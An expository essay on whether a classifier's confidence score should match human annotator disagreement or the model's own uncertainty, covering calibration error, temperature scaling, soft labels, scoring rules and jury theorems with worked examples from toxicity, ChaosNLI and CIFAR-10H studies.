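# Should a model's confidence reflect human disagreement or its own uncertainty?

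## Three things a confidence score can mean

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs or online comments into toxic and harmless. Most classifiers attach a number between 0 and 1 to each answer. Large language models can produce such a number too, either from the probabilities they compute for the possible answers or by writing out a percentage when asked. Engineers call this number the model's confidence and use it to decide which answers to accept and which to hand to a person. Whether that is sensible depends on what the number measures. When people disagree about the right answer, it can measure at least three different things.

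For example, a hundred people might read a comment from a news site, with sixty saying it is toxic and forty saying it is not. A model given the same comment might output 0.6 for "toxic".

The 0.6 may be the chance that the model's answer is correct, where the correct answer is the one most people gave, in this case "toxic". This chance only makes sense over many comments, since the model is simply right about this one. Among all the comments that the model calls toxic with a score of 0.6, the majority of readers should agree with it on about six in ten.

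Or the 0.6 may be a vote share, a forecast that 60% of readers will say yes. In that case the model has done perfectly here. (A model that could foresee the vote exactly would report 0.6 as a vote share but something close to 1 as a figure for accuracy, because sixty votes in a hundred leave no doubt about which side won.)

The remaining possibility is that the model lacks knowledge. Perhaps the comment is full of slang that hardly occurs in the training data, and the model outputs 0.6 because it has learned too little to move the score far from the middle. The score then matches the human vote only by luck. An example from weather forecasting in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows how this lack of knowledge differs from the vote share. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate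 with almost no data, so the stated probability doesn't show how certain the forecaster is of it.

These readings run together in practice. Perspective is a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, and Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* describes its purpose as predicting how other people in a conversation are likely to perceive a comment. That is a vote share. The training labels fit it: in the copy of Google's documentation that the software project ModsysML publishes, a comment gets the label 0.6 if six of ten raters tagged it as toxic. The documentation also glosses a score of 0.9 as "9 out of 10 people would consider this comment toxic". Yet the very next sentence suggests that large publishers spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, "comments about which the model is uncertain". If 0.9 forecasts nine votes in ten, then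 0.5 forecasts five in ten, and a model can have excellent grounds for that forecast. (Perspective itself is about to disappear: Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.)

### Votes and labels

An annotator is a person who labels items, such as comments or images, so that developers can train or test a model on them. The annotator distribution is the share of annotators who gave each answer to one item, here 60% toxic and 40% not toxic. The majority label records only the most common answer, so a model trained on majority labels gets the same training target for a comment that 60 of 100 annotators labeled toxic as for one that all 100 labeled toxic.

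A soft label preserves disagreement among annotators by using the distribution of their labels as the training target, such as (0.6, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments from news sites, provides data for such labels. Its Hugging Face description, *Civil Comments*, defines a comment's toxicity value as the fraction of annotators who marked it toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if seven out of ten people rate a comment "toxic", a model trained on these values might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic.

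A score that represents human disagreement depends on which people are asked. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. So a comment that splits one group of a hundred people 60–40 might split a different hundred 75–25.

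Researchers often condense a distribution into one number, its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answer $k$. A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two answers has 1 bit, and the 60–40 vote has 0.97 bits. The formula applies to both human votes and a model's output probabilities, so it offers a quick but crude way to compare them. Pavlovic (2025) points out in *Understanding Model Calibration* that rearranging the probabilities leaves entropy unchanged, so a model that predicts 40–60 when people voted 60–40 matches the vote exactly on this measure.

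### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to its preferred answer on each of ten inputs. If seven of the ten answers are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only four are right, its confidence is too high by 0.3.

The usual summary across all levels is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ groups, called bins, of similar confidence. Within each bin $B_m$ one takes the gap between the share of right answers, acc, and the average confidence, conf. Then one averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

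$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model labels ten comments, six with a confidence of 0.6 and four with a confidence of 0.9. It gets three of the six right, so its accuracy is 0.5, which is 0.1 below its confidence. It gets three of the four right, so its accuracy is 0.75, which is 0.15 below its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by that group's share of the comments, giving 6/10 × 0.1 + 4/10 × 0.15 = 0.12, where 0 is perfect calibration.

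A low ECE does not make a model useful. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is 0, though it could give the same answers without processing any of the pictures.

Calibration also depends on which answers count as right. Researchers usually use the majority label, but some have begun to try alternatives. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, measures calibration against the fraction of raters who chose a label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) instead uses a label drawn at random from the annotator distribution, arguing that this captures the overconfidence a user experiences when one person's label serves as the check.

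The choice of target can greatly change how well calibrated a model appears. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compared the stated confidence of seven language models with four targets: the model's answer in another run, its answer under another design of the labelling task, the label of one randomly drawn human, and the human majority label. For Mistral Large 3 on one task, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.023 against the model's answers under another design and 0.226 against an individual human's labels. The same stated confidence was therefore very well calibrated as a prediction of the model's own answers under a different design, but poorly calibrated as a prediction of a person's label.

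### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians have an older pair of terms for part of this. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) is uncertainty that remains even for a model that has learned everything the data can teach. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge) comes from the model's own lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word. (It means "head".)

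A 60% vote share on the comment reflects aleatoric uncertainty because it describes how readers differ. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both uncertainties together, explains that if we knew the true distribution of labels for an input exactly, we would have no epistemic uncertainty about that input, even if the distribution gave weight to several answers. Uncertainty that comes from slang unfamiliar to the model is epistemic.

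Accuracy mixes human disagreement with the model's own uncertainty. A model may miss the majority label four times in ten because it has learned too little, or because the votes were close and could easily have gone the other way. If 60% of a population considers a comment toxic and five of its members label it, the majority label will be "not toxic" about 32% of the time. A calibrated score of 0.6 means the model is wrong on about 40% of the comments given that score, but it doesn't distinguish between these causes.

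The line between the two terms is less firm than the textbook definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even a coin toss becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state, so the classification depends on the model used to analyze the toss. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, collect definitions that contradict each other. For example, a learner may have narrowed the probability of "toxic" to two possibilities, 0 or 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses that remain.

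Whether more data reduces a model's uncertainty also depends on where the data comes from. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty and its standard definition, the part that vanishes with more training data, do not always agree. In the counterexample, all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the question concerns a second region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. No number of further examples from the first region would reveal the bit, though a single example from the second would. Similarly, another million comments from news sites may not help a model interpret the slang on a gaming forum.

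Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of a model's doubt may not matter if the system has to answer immediately, because a 60% chance is the same wherever it comes from. The source becomes important once the system can abstain by declining to answer, or escalate by passing the case to a person or a stronger system. A moderator who knows the slang in a comment can supply knowledge the model lacks, but if the comment divides its readers 60–40, the moderator may only add one more opinion to a split the model had already predicted. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying labels, explicitly identifies the choice of which cases to send to a moderator as an open question. Earlier work showed that a model's own uncertainty can be used to select the cases, but not whether using annotator disagreement would select them better.

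### One definition, two readings

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, noticed that researchers on language technology were judging the same object by two different standards. The object is the predictive distribution, the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers for one input. Some researchers treat it as information about model error. They look at the probability $q$ of the model's top answer and ask whether, over all inputs with that $q$,

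$$\Pr(\text{top answer is correct} \mid \text{top probability} = q) = q.$$

Others treat it as information about human label variation, meaning disagreement among annotators that reflects real differences of reading or judgment and not mistakes. They ask whether, for each single input $x$ and each answer $k$, the model's probability $f(k;x)$ equals the share of people who would choose $k$:

$$\Pr(Y = k \mid X = x) = f(k;x).$$

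The equation for model error only has to hold on average over many inputs, and only for the top answer. The equation for human labels must hold for every answer on each input, so testing it requires several annotations per item, which most datasets lack.

The usual wording of calibration covers both meanings. Baan and colleagues quote a 2020 paper by Desai and Durrett, which says that if a calibrated model rates something as 70% likely, "the event should occur 70% of the time". The event could be that the model's answer matches the label, or that an annotator shown this input picks this label. For the toxic comment, the first is the accuracy and the second is the vote share, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which one Desai and Durrett meant.

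Baan and colleagues argue that model error matters for trustworthiness and human variation matters for fairness, and that one distribution should not have to represent both. If a model spreads its probability evenly over all the answers, readers can't tell from the probabilities alone whether every answer is plausible or the prediction shouldn't be trusted. They propose using the predictive distribution to represent the human labels and estimating model error separately, with a module trained to predict mistakes, an ensemble of models, or a measure of how far the input lies from the training data. Such a system could forecast a 60–40 vote on one comment and abstain on another because it has no basis for a forecast.

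Part of their reasoning is that the standard training method fits one function from inputs to probabilities and has no way to represent doubt about whether that function is the right one. The same method can, at least in principle, learn how labels vary if the data record the variation. This is a position paper and reports no experiment in which the divided system does better. It also classifies model error as epistemic uncertainty and human variation as aleatoric, which overlooks errors that come from close votes.

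### From noise to information

For a long time few researchers would have wanted a model to reproduce a 60–40 vote. Most took low agreement among annotators as a sign of a badly defined task or badly trained annotators, and responded with longer guidelines. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) attacked this practice as one of seven "myths" about annotation. In one of its medical examples, annotators disagreed about how antibiotics relate to typhus in a sentence saying that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used in wartime against the insects that carry the disease. They all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment, so the disagreement was a sign that the first sentence was vague. In Aroyo and Welty's experience, stricter guidelines removed disagreement without improving the data, because annotators had to make choices they did not believe in.

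A sceptic could still say that the split votes were mostly carelessness. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They showed some 500 pairs of sentences to 50 raters each and asked how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each. If disagreement were noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value. They did for most pairs, but for 20% they formed a substantial second cluster. Across the dataset, models that allowed for more than one cluster generally predicted held-out ratings better than a single-cluster model. Raters also disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.56 for full paragraphs, though Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part exploratory, since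 longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then checked whether the output probabilities of the language models of the day captured the split, and found that they did not, even on pairs where the models got the majority answer right. Much newer models have not obviously fixed this. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared the stated confidence of six models with the spread of five annotators' scores on 498 requests rated for politeness. No correlation was stronger than 0.14, so the models' confidence carried almost no information about where people disagreed, though this was a single task with few annotators per item.

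The term "human label variation" comes from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all be right. One of the paper's examples is whether a comment is toxic. Plank distinguishes variation from error, such as a slip of attention, but admits that telling the two apart in real data remains an open problem. In 2022, the most common approach was still to merge labels by majority vote or similar methods. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading conferences, still object to a notion of "ground truth" that treats human disagreement as technical noise.

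## Formal argument and benchmarks: calibrating to the majority label

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) imagined a classifier that outputs the annotator distribution exactly, which they called the oracle. If 60 of 100 people call a comment toxic, the oracle outputs 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "not toxic". Baan and colleagues required that any such classifier count as perfectly calibrated, and showed that the standard calibration score, expected calibration error (ECE), violates this requirement.

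The oracle's top answer is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin. But its confidence is the majority's share of the vote, which is below 1 on any item where somebody dissented. The gap between the two gives an ECE of

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{oracle}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k \pi_k(x_i),$$

where $\pi_k(x_i)$ is the share of annotators who gave answer $k$ to item $x_i$. In other words, the oracle's error equals the average share of annotators outside the majority. For a set of comments that all split 60–40, it is 0.4. A model that gave the majority answer to each of those comments with a confidence of 1 would get a perfect 0, though nothing in its output would reveal that anyone disagreed.

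### The oracle on ChaosNLI

To measure the effect on real data, Baan and colleagues used part of ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal built in 2020. Each item in that part is a pair of sentences, and annotators decide whether the second is definitely correct given the first (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Nie, Zhou and Bansal picked items on which at most three of five annotators had agreed in older datasets, and collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items.

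Some of the new votes are almost evenly split. Given the premise that an elderly woman crafts a design on a loom, 35 people accepted "The woman is sewing" as correct, 34 rejected it and 31 chose neutral. On other pairs the disagreement disappeared. All 100 annotators agreed that if a man running a marathon talks to his friend, then there is a man running. At most three of the first five annotators can have agreed on that pair, so five votes evidently give little information about a single item.

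On the roughly 1,500 items from one of the older datasets, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, which means that the majority label received about 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a language model that Baan and colleagues trained for the task, had an ECE of 0.14. It missed the majority label on 26% of the items, yet by this measure it was better calibrated than the oracle, which forecasts the vote perfectly. RoBERTa also scored better on a variant of ECE that covers every answer, not only the top one (0.10, against 0.16 for the oracle).

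Whether this makes ECE wrong depends on what confidence should mean. If it should be the chance that the oracle matches the majority label, 0.6 is too low, and ECE correctly counts it as an error. The argument proves only that one number can't be both the vote share and the chance of matching the majority, except on items where everyone agrees.

### Three measures of distance to the votes

Baan and colleagues proposed three replacements, all of which compare the model with the annotators item by item. The strictest is the human distribution calibration error, or DistCE. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities $f_k$ and the vote shares:

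$$\mathrm{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |f_k(x) - \pi_k(x)|.$$

This is the amount of probability that must move between answers for the model to match the vote. The human entropy calibration error, EntCE, is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the vote. The human ranking calibration score, RankCS, is the share of items on which the model ranks all the answers in the same order as the annotators.

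Suppose people split 60–40 between two labels and the model outputs 90–10. The model ranks the labels correctly, DistCE is 0.3, and EntCE is about −0.5 bits, negative because the model's distribution is more concentrated than the human one. If the model outputs 40–60 instead, EntCE is 0, but the ranking is wrong and DistCE is 0.2.

*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) makes a smaller change for yes-or-no labels. It keeps the bins of ECE but compares the average confidence in each bin with the average vote share.

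### Temperature scaling

Engineers usually repair an overconfident classifier with temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made the standard method. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each answer and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the conversion:

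$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of those odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. A temperature of 0.5 squares the original odds, which gives 81 to 1, or a confidence of about 0.99. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the answers, so it doesn't change accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits always preserves the order.

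Engineers choose $T$ by minimizing the log loss on labeled items that the model did not see in training. The log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the item's label. Adjusting this one number can greatly reduce calibration error. Guo and colleagues report that it cut the ECE of one large image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

But the choice of temperature depends on each item's label. Mattei and Loureiro show that if a model makes no mistakes on the items used for fitting, its log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. The oracle makes no mistakes against majority labels, so the standard repair would ruin its perfect forecast by pushing every probability to 0 or 1.

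For RoBERTa, Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test items themselves, to give the method its best chance, and arrived at 2.0. These were the results on ChaosNLI:

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
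| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Temperature scaling cut ECE by almost four fifths but reduced the average distance to the human distribution only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced the worst errors but left fewer items on which RoBERTa matched the annotators almost exactly. The average entropy difference went from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model's predictions went from too concentrated to too spread out. A single temperature can't avoid this kind of trade-off, because it lowers the model's confidence on every item, including those on which people agree.

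A distance of 0.22 is hard to judge without knowing what a good forecaster would achieve. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated them as a forecast of all 100. They did this twice, then compared how the errors of the two human samples and RoBERTa were distributed across items. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error distributions of the two human samples differed by 0.02. RoBERTa's differed from theirs by 0.50 before scaling and 0.45 after. The human samples have a slight advantage because their votes are part of the target, but that can't account for a gap this large.

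### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. The rule is strictly proper if any other report gets a worse expected score.

Some scoring rules that look sensible reward exaggeration. Suppose 70% of people call an item "toxic", and each forecast is graded against the answer of one random person. If the penalty is the absolute distance between forecast and answer, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.30. If the penalty is the squared distance, the honest forecast has the lower expected penalty, 0.21 compared with 0.30. The Brier score, which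 uses squared distances, is strictly proper, and so is the log loss.

DistCE, which Baan and colleagues call a proper scoring rule, is proper when the target is the full population distribution. But it uses absolute distances, and most datasets have only a few labels per item. With five annotators drawn from a population that splits 70–30, the forecast with the smallest expected DistCE is 0.8 rather than 0.7. The problem disappears with ChaosNLI's hundred labels per item, but a squared or logarithmic score is safer for smaller panels.

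A strictly proper scoring rule also does not correct the labels. If a large panel votes on an item that splits the population 70–30, the majority label will nearly always be the 70% answer, so a strictly proper rule applied to majority labels favors a confidence close to 1 in that answer.

### Why majority labels leave models overconfident

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* formalizes this in two propositions about temperature scaling. The first concerns a group of disputed items on which the majority label is always the same answer, although only a share $q$ of annotators chose it. It assumes that the model gives this answer a probability above $q$ on every item. With majority labels, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss on these items, because it moves the probability toward 1. With the annotator distribution as the target, the loss is lowest when the probability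 equals $q$, so the model's probability has to fall. Items on which everyone agrees contribute the same loss under both targets. The temperature fitted to majority labels is therefore lower than the one fitted to the distribution, and the model remains overconfident relative to the annotators' votes.

A line of algebra gives the same result. If $y^*$ is the majority label of an item, then

$$\text{loss against distribution} - \text{loss against majority label} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k \pi_k\,(z_{y^*} - z_k).$$

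When the model ranks the majority answer first and some annotators disagree, the sum is positive. Changing the target to the annotator distribution then adds to the loss a term that shrinks as $T$ rises, so the best temperature goes up. This doesn't require the model's probability to exceed $q$, so the result is somewhat more general than the proposition states.

The second proposition states that the expected gap between the model's confidence and the majority's vote share never shrinks as the entropy of the vote rises. It assumes that confidence is roughly unrelated to entropy and that the majority's share falls as entropy rises. Either assumption can fail. A 60–20–20 vote has higher entropy than a 55–45–0 vote despite its larger majority, and if a model's confidence fell along with the majority's share, the gap would not grow. In the three combinations of dataset and model that the paper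 plots, however, the gap rises steadily with entropy.

The paper's toy dataset shows how misleading the usual check can be. The dataset has three clusters of points. Annotators all agree about the two outer clusters, but in the middle one 70% choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label there is always the 70% answer. The researchers used majority labels both to train a small neural network and to fit the temperature. They then computed ECE twice, first against the majority labels and then against labels drawn at random from the annotator distribution.

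Temperature scaling lowered the error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against sampled labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.97. With Platt scaling and histogram binning, the error against sampled labels was 9.70% and 9.65%. A developer who looked only at majority labels would have concluded that all three methods had worked. Most of the remaining error was in the middle cluster. If the clusters are equally large, a model that is certain about every point is 30 percentage points too confident on a third of them, so the expected overall error is 10%, close to what was observed.

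### Results on photographs and sentence pairs

The researchers built the toy data to make the problem visible, so the tests on real votes matter more. These tests use two datasets, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues collected about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs in 2019. The photographs fall into ten categories, and their resolution is so low that people sometimes can't tell a cat from a dog. ChaosNLI has 3,113 sentence pairs. The researchers used half of each dataset to fit the calibration methods and half to test them, with two models per dataset.

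The table gives the ECE in percent against labels drawn at random from the annotators. The "full linear map", also called Dirichlet calibration, replaces the single temperature with a separate weight for every pair of answers plus an offset for each answer. It has 110 adjustable numbers for the photographs and 12 for the sentence pairs.

| Method | Labels used for fitting | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 |
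|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | none | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| One temperature | majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Full linear map | majority labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| One temperature | annotator distribution | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| One temperature | one random label per item | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Full linear map | annotator distribution | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |

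Unlike in the toy data, temperature scaling with majority labels still beats no scaling. These models start out so overconfident that even fitting to majority labels gives a temperature above 1. For ResNet-50, that temperature is 2.03, while fitting to the annotator distribution gives 3.18. Scaling with majority labels therefore reduced the models' overconfidence, but not by enough.

The most important comparison is between the two rows for the full linear map. The map has 110 or 12 adjustable numbers, yet it does slightly worse than a single temperature when fitted to majority labels. It does very well when fitted to the annotator distribution, which suggests that the poor result isn't simply overfitting by a flexible method. Predicting a separate temperature for each item from the model's logits didn't help with majority labels either. The error of majority-label scaling stayed flat as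 the fitting set grew, whereas on the photographs about 250 examples were enough for the methods that used the distribution.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* also reports large gains on two collections of skin images, but the disagreement is synthetic. The researchers simulated five or nine dermatologists per image, using a table of how often doctors confuse one diagnosis with another. The simulated disagreement depends only on the diagnosis, so an unmistakable melanoma gets the same expected spread of opinions as a doubtful one. This pattern is much easier to learn than real disagreement, especially for a linear map that adjusts each diagnosis separately. The paper's broadest claim is that the full linear map cuts the error of ordinary temperature scaling by 55–87%, but that range includes results from these images. On the real votes, the range is 71–84%.

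### Why one random label per item is enough

Fifty labels per photograph cost a lot of money, and fitting a temperature doesn't require them. If $a$ is a label drawn at random from the annotators of an item, then the expected log loss for that one label is the log loss against the whole distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[-\log p_a\right] = -\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k.$$

A single randomly drawn label is weak evidence of how people disagree about one item, but all the items share the same temperature, so the randomness averages out over thousands of them. In the middle cluster of the toy data, single random labels would give the minority answer for about 30% of the points. Fitting the temperature requires this information, which majority labels lose because they never give the minority answer.

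With one label per photograph, five repetitions on ResNet-50 gave an average temperature of 3.17 and an error of 1.53%. With all the labels, the figures were 3.18 and 1.51%. Across all eight combinations of dataset and model, including the synthetic ones, the two errors differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* found much the same for the severity of cyberbullying on Instagram. A linear map with 12 parameters matched the annotators equally well whether it was fitted to one label per comment or to five.

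This has an odd consequence. A developer who could afford only one annotator per item, and assigned them at random, has better labels for setting a temperature than a developer who paid for five and kept only the majority label. (Checking a forecast for an individual item is another matter and still takes many labels.)

### How far the target matters

The model has not learned where people disagree, even though its ECE fell threefold. ECE is an average over bins even when the labels come from random annotators, so overconfidence on a disputed item can cancel out underconfidence on a clear one. The Brier score doesn't allow this cancellation, and it shows a smaller improvement, most of which came from ordinary temperature scaling on majority labels. For RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI, the Brier score was 0.650 without scaling, 0.537 with a temperature fitted to majority labels and 0.520 with one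 fitted to the annotator distribution.

Another result in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* supports this reading, from a method that uses no information about disagreement. The method takes the average probability the model gives to answers other than the majority label, say 20%, and spreads that much of every label evenly over all the answers before fitting the temperature. This reduced the error from 4.29% to 1.57% for ResNet-50 and from 10.55% to 4.16% for RoBERTa-Large. It helped much less for one of the models on skin images (17.04% to 15.49%), where that average was a poor guide to the simulated disagreement. Still, if a method that doesn't use the votes can achieve most of the gain, the models mainly needed to be less confident overall.

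*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* allows a direct comparison of calibration target and flexibility on 9,553 comments with five real labels each. The score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes. The uncalibrated model scored 0.294. Even a perfect model would score about 0.069, because five votes are a small sample.

| | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to the annotator distribution |
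|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| Full linear map | 0.164 | 0.144 |

Moving from majority labels to the distribution improved the score by about 0.02, and so did moving from one temperature to the full map. On this task, then, target and flexibility mattered about equally, and extra flexibility helped even with majority labels. On two other datasets, one about irony and one about abuse aimed at chatbots, the map fitted to the distribution did no better than a temperature fitted to majority labels. So the rule that the target matters more than the flexibility of the method holds clearly for ECE against sampled labels on CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, but it is not general. (Researchers can also use the distribution earlier, as the target for training the model itself.)

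### The assumption about the target

Both formal arguments assume that a model's confidence should match the annotator distribution. Baan and colleagues state this requirement explicitly, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* builds it into a definition, in which an item's "true label" is the answer of a randomly chosen annotator. A developer who wants to know how often the model will match the majority can accept the mathematics and still prefer the lower temperature. In the toy data, confidence at that temperature matched the rate of agreement with the majority with an error of 1.11%.

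The paper suggests that developers who need calibration against majority labels can first fit the model to the annotator distribution and then apply ordinary temperature scaling. If both steps adjust only a single temperature, the first has no effect on the result, because the second resets the temperature to the value that best fits the majority labels. The developer therefore has to choose whether confidence should match the annotator distribution or the majority labels, or report a separate number for each.

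Baan and colleagues also concede that a single distribution for all annotators is a simplification, since the votes may mix groups with different views, and that careless annotators distort the vote shares. Even a careful and representative vote may not be the right target for every task. A blurred photograph of a cat shows a cat even if most annotators see a dog, so the share of votes for an answer may differ from the probability that it is correct.

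## Conceptual argument: what a split vote is evidence of

Suppose sixty people say a blurred photograph shows a cat and forty say it shows a dog. Whether this justifies 60% confidence in "cat" depends on why people misjudge such photographs. For other questions, it also depends on whether there is a correct answer.

### Independent judges of a fact

In the simplest case the question has a true answer, each judge finds it 60% of the time, and one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. A majority then does much better than any single judge. If $n$ is odd and each judge is right with probability $p$, the chance that the majority is right is

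$$\sum_{h>n/2} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ this gives 68% for five judges and 98% for 101, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785. On a typical question, about 60% of the 101 judges vote for the correct answer. A model that gave the majority's answer and reported the vote share as its confidence would therefore report about 60% when its chance of being right was 98%.

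The 98% is an average over all the ways the 101 votes might fall. Once the votes are in, the split itself carries information. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, generalizes another formula of Condorcet's and derives the chance that the majority is right, given the votes:

$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{m}}$$

Here $r$ is the probability of the majority's answer before anyone votes, and $m$ is the margin, the number of votes by which the majority won. The proportion of votes appears nowhere. If both answers start out equally likely and the judges are right 60% of the time, five votes with the same 60% share give very different results:

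| Vote | Margin | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 1 | 60% |
| 6–4 | 2 | 69% |
| 12–8 | 4 | 84% |
| 30–20 | 10 | 98% |
| 60–40 | 20 | 99.97% |

Only the 3–2 vote justifies 60% confidence, and it is a coincidence that this equals the majority's share of the vote. The two minority votes cancel two of the majority votes, which leaves one vote from a judge who is right 60% of the time.

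The vote share can also be too high. If five such judges unanimously report a condition that only one patient in a hundred has, the formula gives a 7% probability that the patient has it. The majority's answer can even be the less likely one. List's formula assumes that judges are equally good at recognizing both answers, but suppose that doctors report a tumor on 60% of the scans that contain one and on 10% of the scans that don't. If half of all scans contain a tumor and two doctors out of five report one, there is a 76% chance that the tumor is real.

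In practice nobody knows the judges' accuracy exactly. List compares a 12–0 vote with a 507–493 vote. By the formula, the second is slightly stronger evidence because its margin is 14. This looks odd because the formula treats $p$ as known, whereas a thousand judges who split almost evenly are probably little better than chance. If every accuracy from 50% to 100% is equally plausible at the outset, the 12–0 majority is almost certainly right, while the 507–493 majority has only a 67% chance of being right. Romeijn and Atkinson show in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* that when accuracy is unknown, the answer depends on the size of the jury as well as the margin. The same calculation gives the majority in the 60–40 vote about a 98% chance of being right, so the vote share is still much too low as an estimate of that chance.

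### Shared mistakes

All of these figures assume that the judges' errors are independent, which is usually false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even judges who never talk to each other can be right or wrong together because of common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at the problem. If a blurred photograph makes a cat look like a dog, a hundred people who look at it may all say "dog", and asking another hundred would not reveal the mistake.

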